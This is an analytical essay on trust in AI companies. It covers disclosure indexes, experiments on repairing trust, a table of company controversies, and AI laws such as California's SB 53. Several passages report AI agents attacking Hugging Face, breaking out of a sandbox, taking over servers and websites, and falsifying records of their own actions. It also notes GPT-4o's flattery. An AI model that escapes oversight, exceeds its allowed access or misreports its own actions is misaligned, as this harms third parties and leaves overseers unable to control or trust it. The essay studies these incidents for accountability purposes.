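The 80,000 Hours job board still had an entry for OpenAI in August 2026. By then, it was also restricting its listings for Anthropic and Google DeepMind to jobs in AI safety, policy and security, and it listed 39 such jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind. A newcomer who saw only the current board could mistake the restriction on OpenAI for ordinary policy, because the evidence of lost trust is in what the board's manager wrote in 2024.

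### A study of the White House commitments

Researchers have measured what companies disclose much more carefully than they have measured trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the White House's 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations or limits which staff can reach its model weights. A company got a point when the researchers found public documents showing that it met the indicator.

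Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company could therefore improve its score by publishing more.

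OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which joined last, scored 13%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was one indicator out of 30, which means very little because the two scorers at first disagreed on about seven indicators for a typical company.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company might have good security but keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Some companies also do little model development, so this commitment hardly applies to them. But each indicator in this area was met by at least one company, which suggests that others could have disclosed more without endangering their models.

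A zero in this study means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof of what they did. The scoring can also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

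OpenAI ranked first for the year in which people learned about its exit agreements. The researchers excluded leaks and journalism, so the agreements could not affect its score. This rule is fair for comparing disclosures, but it leaves out the kind of evidence that most often damaged trust in OpenAI. One of the five indicators that OpenAI failed did relate to its critics' complaints, because the researchers found too little evidence that it gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

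### Two indexes of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of academics and governance experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. The panel uses public material and the companies' own answers to a questionnaire. Five of the eight companies returned the questionnaire for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025). The institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) reproduces some answers. Some companies said outsiders had tested a model before the company began using it widely internally, and others said the testing came after. The answers are useful, but readers must trust the companies to have answered truthfully.

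Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Anthropic came first in the institute's July 2026 grades with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top companies' grades had hardly changed since December, even though the institute found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments.

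OpenAI's one notable gain was in risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic the best score in every area in December. In July, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Axios covered the results on 7 July, two days after OpenAI's staff discovered that AI agents had taken control of one of the company's internal servers. The public did not learn of the incident until August, and the experts, who graded the tests OpenAI had described, could not take it into account.

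A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had advised Google DeepMind to publish a full whistleblowing policy "to match OpenAI’s transparency standard". OpenAI had thus become a model of openness on whistleblowing policy about a year after the dispute over its exit agreements. That dispute lowered trust in OpenAI, but it may also have helped improve the company's disclosure record by prompting it to publish a better policy.

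Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a purer measure of disclosure. Its researchers score companies on 100 indicators, including the data and computing power behind a model, its abilities and risks, and how people use it. Wang and colleagues based their method on it. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new indicators and covered companies the researchers had not scored before, so companies may not have become that much more secretive in a year.

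The Stanford index also covers many facts that matter for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. IBM scored 95 in 2025, far above OpenAI and Anthropic. It had scored only 53% in the study of the White House commitments, which used older evidence and put more weight on safety and security. Even measures of openness can therefore score the same company differently, depending on what the researchers want it to disclose.

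| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 1st | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Top three | Top three, C |
| Google | 77% | Top three | Top three, C |
| Meta | 67% | 6th | 4th |
| xAI | Did not sign | 4th | 7th, failed |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 7th | Failed |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not included | Last, failed |

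The two editions of the safety index describe their grading scales differently, so a small change in a grade may mean nothing. xAI's fall of three places is more informative and is consistent with the company's thin safety reports. But the fall doesn't show a loss of trust among readers who never believed xAI.

### Whose trust the evidence can show

Forum discussions exaggerate distrust if critics post more often than everyone else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people distrust a company. If one in five of them writes a post about the company, but only one in fifty of the others does, the critics will write 20 of the 38 posts. A reader would think the community was evenly divided when 90% of it did not distrust the company. Vote scores don't show how many people agree either. Raemon's post had a score of 266, but the forum gives more weight to votes from established users and subtracts votes against.

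Angry critics can also overstate the facts. During the argument over the job board, one critic wrote that OpenAI's whole safety team had resigned, then corrected the claim but kept the same conclusion.

Other pressures make forum users look more trusting than they are. One writer claimed that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky for people who depended on the field's largest funder, while criticising OpenAI had become fairly safe. If this impression is right, the two companies' reputations on the forums are hard to compare.

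Employees know more than forum writers, but their equity gives them a reason to keep quiet. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, so an employee who damaged the company's reputation might have reduced the value of their stake just before they could sell it. Coxon's criticism is unusual partly because he left before he had a stake in Anthropic. Praise from someone with no stake is stronger evidence than praise from an employee with equity, though the employee's praise may still be true, since people also join and stay at a company because they believe in it.

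Observers can also easily mistake old distrust for new. Some people in the safety community think that nobody should be building these systems, and they criticise the companies after every controversy. Their criticism may be right, but it does not show that trust fell. *Big Picture AI Safety* has the opposite problem. It lacks some long-standing critics because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations and a frequent critic of the companies, was available for an interview. The most useful witnesses to a loss of trust are people who can say what they once believed and what they did because of it. Ruben Bloom's recollection of Anthropic's assurances about the frontier comes close to this kind of account.

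Job applicants would be especially useful to study because, unlike evaluators, they can usually choose another company. If safety researchers became less willing to accept jobs at a company after a controversy, and its pay and competitors had not changed much, that would be better evidence of lost trust than many more forum posts. Companies know how many of their offers safety researchers turn down, and could ask them why.

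## Which company responses restored trust

Nobody polls the safety community about particular companies, so nobody knows exactly how much trust any of them has won back. But psychologists have tested apologies, denials and promises in experiments, and AI companies have tried all three in public.

### Apologies and denials

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The interviewer mentioned an accusation that the accountant had filed a return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

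Kim and colleagues found that an apology generally worked better than a denial when a job candidate was accused of incompetence. When she was accused of dishonesty, students thought she had more integrity if she denied it, and they were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. There was no clear difference of this kind in how competent they thought she was or in their willingness to take a risk on her.

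Their explanation is that people excuse a single poor performance but treat a single dishonest act as proof of bad character. Apologising for a mistake therefore admits little and suggests that the person will improve, while apologising for a lie confirms bad character.

In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the accountant guilty. Overall, a false denial did more damage than an apology. But if she was guilty of dishonesty, a false denial did almost no more damage than an apology on most measures. Kim and colleagues called this irrational and warned that it rewards lying. Neither response fully repaired trust. Ratings rose after she spoke, but were generally still lower than those a separate group of students gave before hearing the accusation.

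Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, also compared denial with apology, but for a company. They had 282 students at a Swedish university read invented news stories about an energy firm accused of bribery. When the evidence was weak, students rated the firm's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 if it denied the charge and 2.44 if it apologised. When the evidence included hidden-camera footage, the scores were 3.16 and 2.43. Denial also made students clearly more willing to rely on the firm when the evidence was weak. With the footage, it had no clear advantage on this measure but did no worse than an apology.

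These results do not show that denial restores trust. All four integrity scores were below the middle of the scale, and the students gave no ratings before the accusation. They rated even the stronger evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so many may have thought the firm could be innocent. Fuoli and colleagues tested only the first reaction, so their results do not show which response works better in the long run.

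### Honest conduct after a lie

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied whether trust comes back when someone starts to behave well. Its 262 participants played seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Money that was passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

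The experimenters secretly controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Half the participants received notes before the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some participants received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

The table gives each message's estimated effect, in percentage points, on the chance that a participant would pass the money. The last row combines two of the published estimates.

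| Message | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| A promise, with no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| An apology, with no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| A promise after earlier lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |

In round 3, participants who had received the false notes were no more suspicious than those whose partner had taken their money without saying anything. When the partner later began to behave well, people who had not been lied to soon started passing money again, while many of those who had been lied to held back.

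A promise greatly sped up the recovery of trust, but only if the partner had not already lied. By round 6 the promise made little difference, because participants could judge the partner by its actions. The apology had no significant effect at any stage. It included no explanation or offer of compensation, and Schweitzer and colleagues thought a fuller one might have worked.

The researchers concluded that trust never fully recovers from deception, but they based this strong claim on a few honest rounds and a statistical projection. The false notes had also persuaded more people to pass money early on, so these participants were let down more often, which may explain part of the lasting damage. *Prosocial Lies* reports four studies in which well-meant lies increased trust, making people more willing to pass money in the same kind of game. Few of the AI companies' omissions would count as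 well-meant, because most mainly protected the company.

### Companies that report their own bad news

People usually judge a wrongdoer less harshly if they hear about the wrong from the wrongdoer first, an effect researchers call "stealing thunder". In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) asked what such a confession should contain. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. The students learned of it either from an oversight committee or from the politician, who in some versions explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the donation.

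Across this and five other experiments, both kinds of explanation made the person seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert. This is useful to an AI company in the first days after an incident, when it may not yet know the cause but can say how it noticed the problem. But the explanation has to be true and reasonably flattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did not expect a confession to help if the person admitted that a whistleblower had forced it.

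Reporting one's own bad news does not always help. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that it made no difference for companies that already had a good reputation. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that self-disclosure may not work equally well everywhere.

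The finding about persuasion probably matters most for the safety community, whose members often read company blog posts for what they leave out. They may still give a company credit for confessing if they think it could have kept quiet. By that standard, Anthropic's report of its agents' break-ins is a better candidate for such credit than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

### From strangers in a laboratory to companies

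Schweitzer and colleagues could isolate the effect of what a partner said by holding the partner's conduct constant, which nobody can do with OpenAI. Their participants also had money at stake, although the experimenters paid them for only one randomly chosen round.

But Schweitzer and colleagues' participants always saw how their partner behaved. Even someone who kept the $6 learned afterwards what the partner would have returned. The researchers acknowledged that this made trust easier to recover. The safety community often can't see how an AI company behaves, so a company may train its models carefully for two years after a controversy and still regain little trust.

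The timing is different too. Participants saw five honest acts in under two hours, while a company that has promised to publish its system cards on time can show that it keeps this promise only when it releases a model. Between releases, the same critics watch its other promises and can quote its old statements. Experiments with strangers don't settle whether this long acquaintance makes people more or less forgiving. Schweitzer and colleagues expected a betrayal to do more harm in an established relationship. Kim and colleagues expected their results to hold in established relationships, but had not tested this.

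Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, give further reasons for caution. In an organisation, many people usually share the blame, insiders know much of what happened, and a single statement is rarely enough. They therefore reject denial as a response to a real organisational failure and propose a process in four stages:

1. The organisation quickly admits that the failure happened, expresses regret and promises an investigation. It fixes any causes it is sure of, but does not yet try to explain the whole failure.
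2. It investigates the causes accurately and openly, without rushing or stalling.
3. It apologises where it was responsible, compensates those it harmed and changes the practices that led to the failure.
4. It checks whether the changes have worked.

Gillespie and Dietz also distinguish between showing trustworthiness, for example by apologising, and accepting controls that make bad behaviour harder. They argue that controls matter more after an integrity failure, because a dishonest organisation can also pretend to be honest. Controls should help most if the organisation adopts them voluntarily and nothing else it does contradicts them.

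Their paper offers a theory with no new data. It concerns employees' trust in their employer, so it applies better to safety staff inside the companies than to forum writers. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey (2014) later studied one company trying to recover from an integrity failure. They found support for open investigations, accurate explanations, apologies, penance and reform, and also drew attention to changes of leadership. A single case cannot show which of these measures were effective.

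### What the AI companies did

The table compares fifteen episodes. It leaves out the dispute over Anthropic's redactions in November 2026, which is too recent to judge. "None known" means no critic is on record as having changed their mind.

| Episode | First response | Later correction | Change of policy | Could outsiders check the change? | Did later conduct match it? | Did named critics revise their view? |
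|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Altman apologised and said he had not known | Release of most leavers | No more standard gag clauses | Partly, by asking leavers | Apparently | Piper, partly; Markov, no |
| OpenAI's missing computing power, 2024 | No announcement | None known | Closure of the team | No | Does not apply | None known; Leike joined Anthropic |
| Anthropic's severance agreements, 2024 | An admission with a misleading aside | A partial clarification | No more standard gag clauses | Partly, by asking leavers | Apparently | Habryka, no |
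| Epoch AI and FrontierMath, 2025 | "We own this error" | An account of the contract | Disclosure of funding and access | Mostly, from public notices | Yes, in public | Meemi, on one rumour |
| Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 2025 | Google called the release experimental | A short card, then a fuller report | No timetable | Yes, from publication dates | Longer reports; timing unclear | None known |
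| Meta's special Llama 4, 2025 | Meta said it tries many variants | None known | Only at LMArena | Yes, from LMArena's rules | Unclear | None known |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | A thin explanation | A full postmortem | Notice of model updates | Partly | Partly; routing began without notice | Willison, yes |
| Grok's altered prompt, 2025 | xAI blamed an unnamed person | None known | Publication of prompts | Partly | Unclear | None known |
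| Grok 4's missing card, 2025 | Silence | A card within six weeks | None announced | Yes, from publication dates | Grok 4.1's card came on time | None known |
| ChatGPT's routing, 2025 | Confirmation the next day | A note under some replies | More visible switching | Partly | No; a similar lapse in 2026 | None known |
| Claude's worse answers, 2025–26 | A brief notice | Two detailed postmortems | More testing | Mostly not | Partly; new faults in 2026 | Willison gave some credit |
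| Anthropic's dropped pause, 2026 | Anthropic announced and explained it | Several clarifications | Risk Reports in place of the pause | Partly, from the reports | It met two early goals | Williams and Freund, yes; Habryka, no |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | An apology within two days | Visible switching | No hidden limits of this kind | Partly | No known breach | None known |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | A statement that flattered its monitoring | A 37-page report | Outside assessors | Partly, through the assessors | Less access than Altman promised | None known |
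| Break-ins by Anthropic's agents, 2026 | A quick report that blamed the test setup | A retraction and a fourth incident | Regular reports; limits on internet access | Partly | The first regular report came in October | None known |

The last column is weak evidence because people who change their minds often don't say so. Piper, Willison, and Williams and Freund revised their views most clearly, but even they had warmed only to a particular decision or document, which falls short of trusting the company.

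### Denials and apologies

The OpenAI exit agreements are the clearest case of documents undermining a denial. The papers Vox published did not prove that Altman had lied about the equity provision, but many people concluded that he had, and Markov repeated the accusation in court almost a year later. By contrast, the accountant in Kim and colleagues' experiment lost very little trust by lying about dishonesty.

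The difference may be that the students judged the accountant once and never dealt with her again, while the safety community had to decide whether to believe Altman's next statement. The denial may also have done little harm by itself, since the agreements would have angered people even if he had admitted everything on the first day.

Other denials don't fit this pattern well because nobody disproved them. Anthropic denied that it had made Claude worse on purpose, and its postmortem supported that. An OpenAI researcher made a denial about FrontierMath, which Meemi provisionally accepted. These cases are consistent with the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which denying worked better than apologising if evidence later cleared the accused.

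Most companies that apologised also changed something, so there is hardly a case of apology alone. The closest is Altman's apology of 18 May 2024, five days before OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements. The apology did not end the criticism, and Piper thought the release was a big improvement on the apology. This is consistent with the apology's weak effect in the game.

AI companies now apologise often, but that alone may not make their apologies less convincing. FORRT's *Apologies demanded yet devalued*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2026 study of 1,075 Australians that tested whether political apologies lose force as they become common and failed to reproduce the effect. If an AI company's third apology is less convincing than its first, a likelier reason is that the company kept failing after the earlier ones.

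### Reversals

OpenAI and Anthropic both quickly reversed policies that had caused outrage, which stopped most of the harm. After the reversals, former OpenAI staff could criticise the company, and researchers using Fable 5 would see when Anthropic had sent their request to a weaker model.

Reversing course did less for the companies' reputations. OpenAI had already released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements when the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board wrote that he had lost confidence in the company, though he had other reasons too. Still, this is roughly what we would expect from the game. A reversal is an honest act, but people who think the company deceived them will want to see several more honest acts before they trust it again.

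Anthropic did not restore its dropped promise to pause, yet Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. Habryka, who also thought the old policy unworkable, remained angry about how employees had described it. A good explanation can evidently persuade people that a new policy is sensible without persuading them that the company was honest about the old one.

### Postmortems

OpenAI's second account of GPT-4o's flattery won Willison over within days of the first, and he also welcomed Anthropic's detailed postmortems on Claude. These incidents were mainly failures of competence, and the experiments also suggest that admitting fault works well after such failures.

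Willison is a software developer who values a good engineering report, so his reaction may be a poor guide to the views of people whose main worry is whether a company will keep its promises on catastrophic risk. He also approved of the explanation before anyone could see whether OpenAI would keep the promises that went with it. Within five months, users discovered that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. New faults likewise appeared less than six months after Anthropic's first postmortem on Claude.

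The long report on the Hugging Face attack fits least well. It was far more detailed than OpenAI's first statement, but its most damaging detail was that staff had seen warnings and let the test continue. Gillespie and Dietz anticipated that a frank report can lower trust at first because it reveals faults that nobody outside knew about. They argued that hiding the findings would do more harm, which seems right for OpenAI, since so many people inside the company knew about the warnings.

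Anthropic's retraction of its first explanation for the break-ins supports another part of their advice, which is to investigate a failure before explaining it.

### Outside checks

Epoch AI probably recovered trust most fully of the organisations in the table. It admitted its mistake and explained the contract, and for almost two years it has published its work with exact, public notices about funding and access. Its largest funder has increased its grants. In the game, too, trust returned because people could see their partner behave well round after round.

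Epoch was an evaluator, though, and it had concealed someone else's role more than its own test results. An AI developer would find it harder to make its conduct this visible. OpenAI partly did so when it let METR and Redwood Research examine the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and then brought assessors inside the company. But it also dismissed the employee who had dealt with METR, for reasons that outsiders cannot judge. Gillespie and Dietz thought contradictory signals of this sort could spoil an attempt to repair trust.

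An outside check can also reduce trust. Epoch's own test of o3 and METR's notice about Anthropic's redactions both gave readers new reasons for doubt. Both checks still succeeded, because their purpose is to help people trust a company as much as it deserves.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as relying on someone you cannot monitor, so people who believe only what METR has confirmed do not trust the company in this sense. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which binding contracts made it harder for trust to develop, because people credited the contract for the other side's good behaviour. Outside checks may have the same effect. That might be acceptable to the safety community, since a researcher who needs to know whether a model is dangerous benefits more from a reliable fact than from trust in the company.

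### Whether companies need the trust back

Some people doubt that AI companies have much reason to repair trust. In the game, a partner who lied made more money in the first two rounds but less afterwards, because people stopped passing it money. The safety community mostly has no money to withhold. A customer choosing a programming assistant can test how well it writes code, and may not care whether the company kept a promise about computing power.

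One forum writer contrasted AI with industries such as financial auditing, where companies need a reputation for care and honesty to succeed and quickly go bankrupt if they break trust. Auditors mainly sell their credibility, since investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves. Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002, within a year of Enron's bankruptcy.

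The same writer thought AI could have developed in a similar way, with a few companies so trustworthy that using a less careful competitor would look irresponsible. Instead, people assume that uploading a patient's records to a chatbot is a breach of confidence, and the companies do little to prove otherwise. An OpenAI employee disagreed that the leading companies were untrustworthy. He argued that they had changed their views because they kept learning new things from the field, and said that OpenAI had to keep earning its users' trust.

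The auditing comparison slightly overstates how well concern for reputation keeps auditors honest. Andersen had strong commercial reasons to protect its name but still approved Enron's accounts, and its clients left because of the criminal prosecution as well as the damage to its reputation.

The AI companies' behaviour partly supports the sceptics. The fastest reversals came when employees or paying customers were angry. OpenAI began releasing former staff from its exit terms within a week, and Anthropic dropped the hidden limits on Fable 5 within two days. Criticism of Google's late model card came mainly from campaigners, journalists and politicians, and Google did not agree to a timetable. xAI never explained why Grok 4 had no card at release. But OpenAI's safety researchers, who were also employees, repeatedly asked for the computing power the company had promised them and did not get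 it.

Epoch AI's recovery also fits the sceptics' argument. Its business is much closer to an auditor's than to OpenAI's, because its benchmark results are of little use to anyone who doubts its independence. The FrontierMath dispute therefore threatened Epoch's business the most, and Epoch did the most thorough work to repair trust.

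## Laws that make disclosure compulsory

A company that doesn't need the safety community's trust may still have to satisfy a regulator. California and the European Union now require some of the disclosures that AI companies only promised in 2023 and 2024, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

California's first attempt failed in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill in July 2025 as a "trust, but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

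### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The main duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day it deploys the model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played (a system card will do);
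- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- tell that office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

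A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is under 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

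The public sees only some of this, because incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must report the incidents to legislators each year, with the companies' names removed.

### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it adopts California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. But the New York law lets the state's financial regulator write detailed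 rules, whereas California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Incidents must be reported within 72 hours, according to The Machine Herald's AI-written article *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), and Hochul's office gave the same figure in 2025.

The European Union's binding law is the AI Act, and companies can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time of release, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore gets more information than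 the regulator in California does, though the public may get less than it would there.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk", from 10²⁵ operations |
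| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could replace its rules with weaker ones.

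### How much the laws owe to earlier controversies

In SB 53's findings, the legislature doesn't name any company or episode. It comes closest when it complains that some developers' reports are not "consistent and sufficient". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is slightly more pointed in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025). It criticises model cards for varying widely in depth, and repeats the expert group's comparison with tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer. These documents don't show whether legislators had the late reports of that spring in mind, though they may well have.

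It is easier to ask what the law would have done about each kind of dispute.

| Dispute | Would SB 53 have applied? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on criticism by leavers | Hardly. It protects reports to authorities and managers, not public criticism |
| Unannounced model changes | Only if the new version was "substantially modified" |
| Late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Yes, if the models used enough computing power |
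| GPT-5.4 Pro's missing system card | Probably not, if it is the ordinary model run several times |
| OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath | No |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | No. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
| Break-ins by AI agents | No, according to the state |

The law works best against late safety reports. It counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless they are mainly helping to develop or test it. Google therefore could not have avoided the reporting duty by calling a public release "experimental". For Pro models, the law is narrower than the voluntary promises, which covered models *or systems*.

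SB 53 does little to hold a company to its past promises. A company can change its framework first and has 30 days to tell the public, which is laxer than Anthropic's own rule. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. When it dropped its commitment to pause two months later, it was probably not changing the legally binding document. A company that faces penalties for breaking its framework has a reason to put its boldest promises in other documents or stop making them.

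### Protection for employees who report dangers

SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

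A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a problem must rely on older California law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. Late amendments also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these changes for narrowing who qualifies.

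The 2024 letter on the right to warn had called for more than SB 53 provides, including an anonymous route to an independent organisation and freedom to speak in public. SB 53 might not have helped Tomek Korbak either. He says OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which is not one of the recipients the law lists.

Senator Grassley, who had pressed OpenAI for its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers or security lapses to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and would stop employers from making them sign those rights away. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

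Some company policies go further than SB 53. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy, in October 2024. That month, Anthropic committed in its RSP that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or revealing that the clause existed. This directly addressed the complaint about its severance agreements. But a company can rewrite its own policy, so employees who rely on one have to trust the company not to change it.

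### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its new model for programmers, which Altman said was the first to reach "High" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken that framework, and therefore the law. The group said that a "High" rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

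OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which its tests and internal experts had found the model lacked. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card.

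Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and was relying on proxies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also says the model can "take on long-running tasks". This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim, because a task can be long for a programmer and still not require the autonomy the framework refers to.

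The weakest part of OpenAI's position is the timing. The company published its interpretation of the rule in the system card for the model that the rule might have restrained, so nobody outside could judge the interpretation on its merits first. Anthropic's timing had also drawn suspicion when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling seems to have become public since. The Midas Project cannot take the case to court itself. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own plan, may change it, and only has to follow it and describe it honestly.

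### Why the state received no report of the break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models did not meet it either. Nor did an incident Reuters uncovered in September, in which agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May.

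The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This fourth category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the exclusion covered OpenAI's test.

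That is debatable. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. METR and Redwood Research later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions, and published this 16 days after Snow testified. But the state could reasonably have decided that the falsification didn't raise the risk of catastrophe enough. In September, its spokesperson maintained that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

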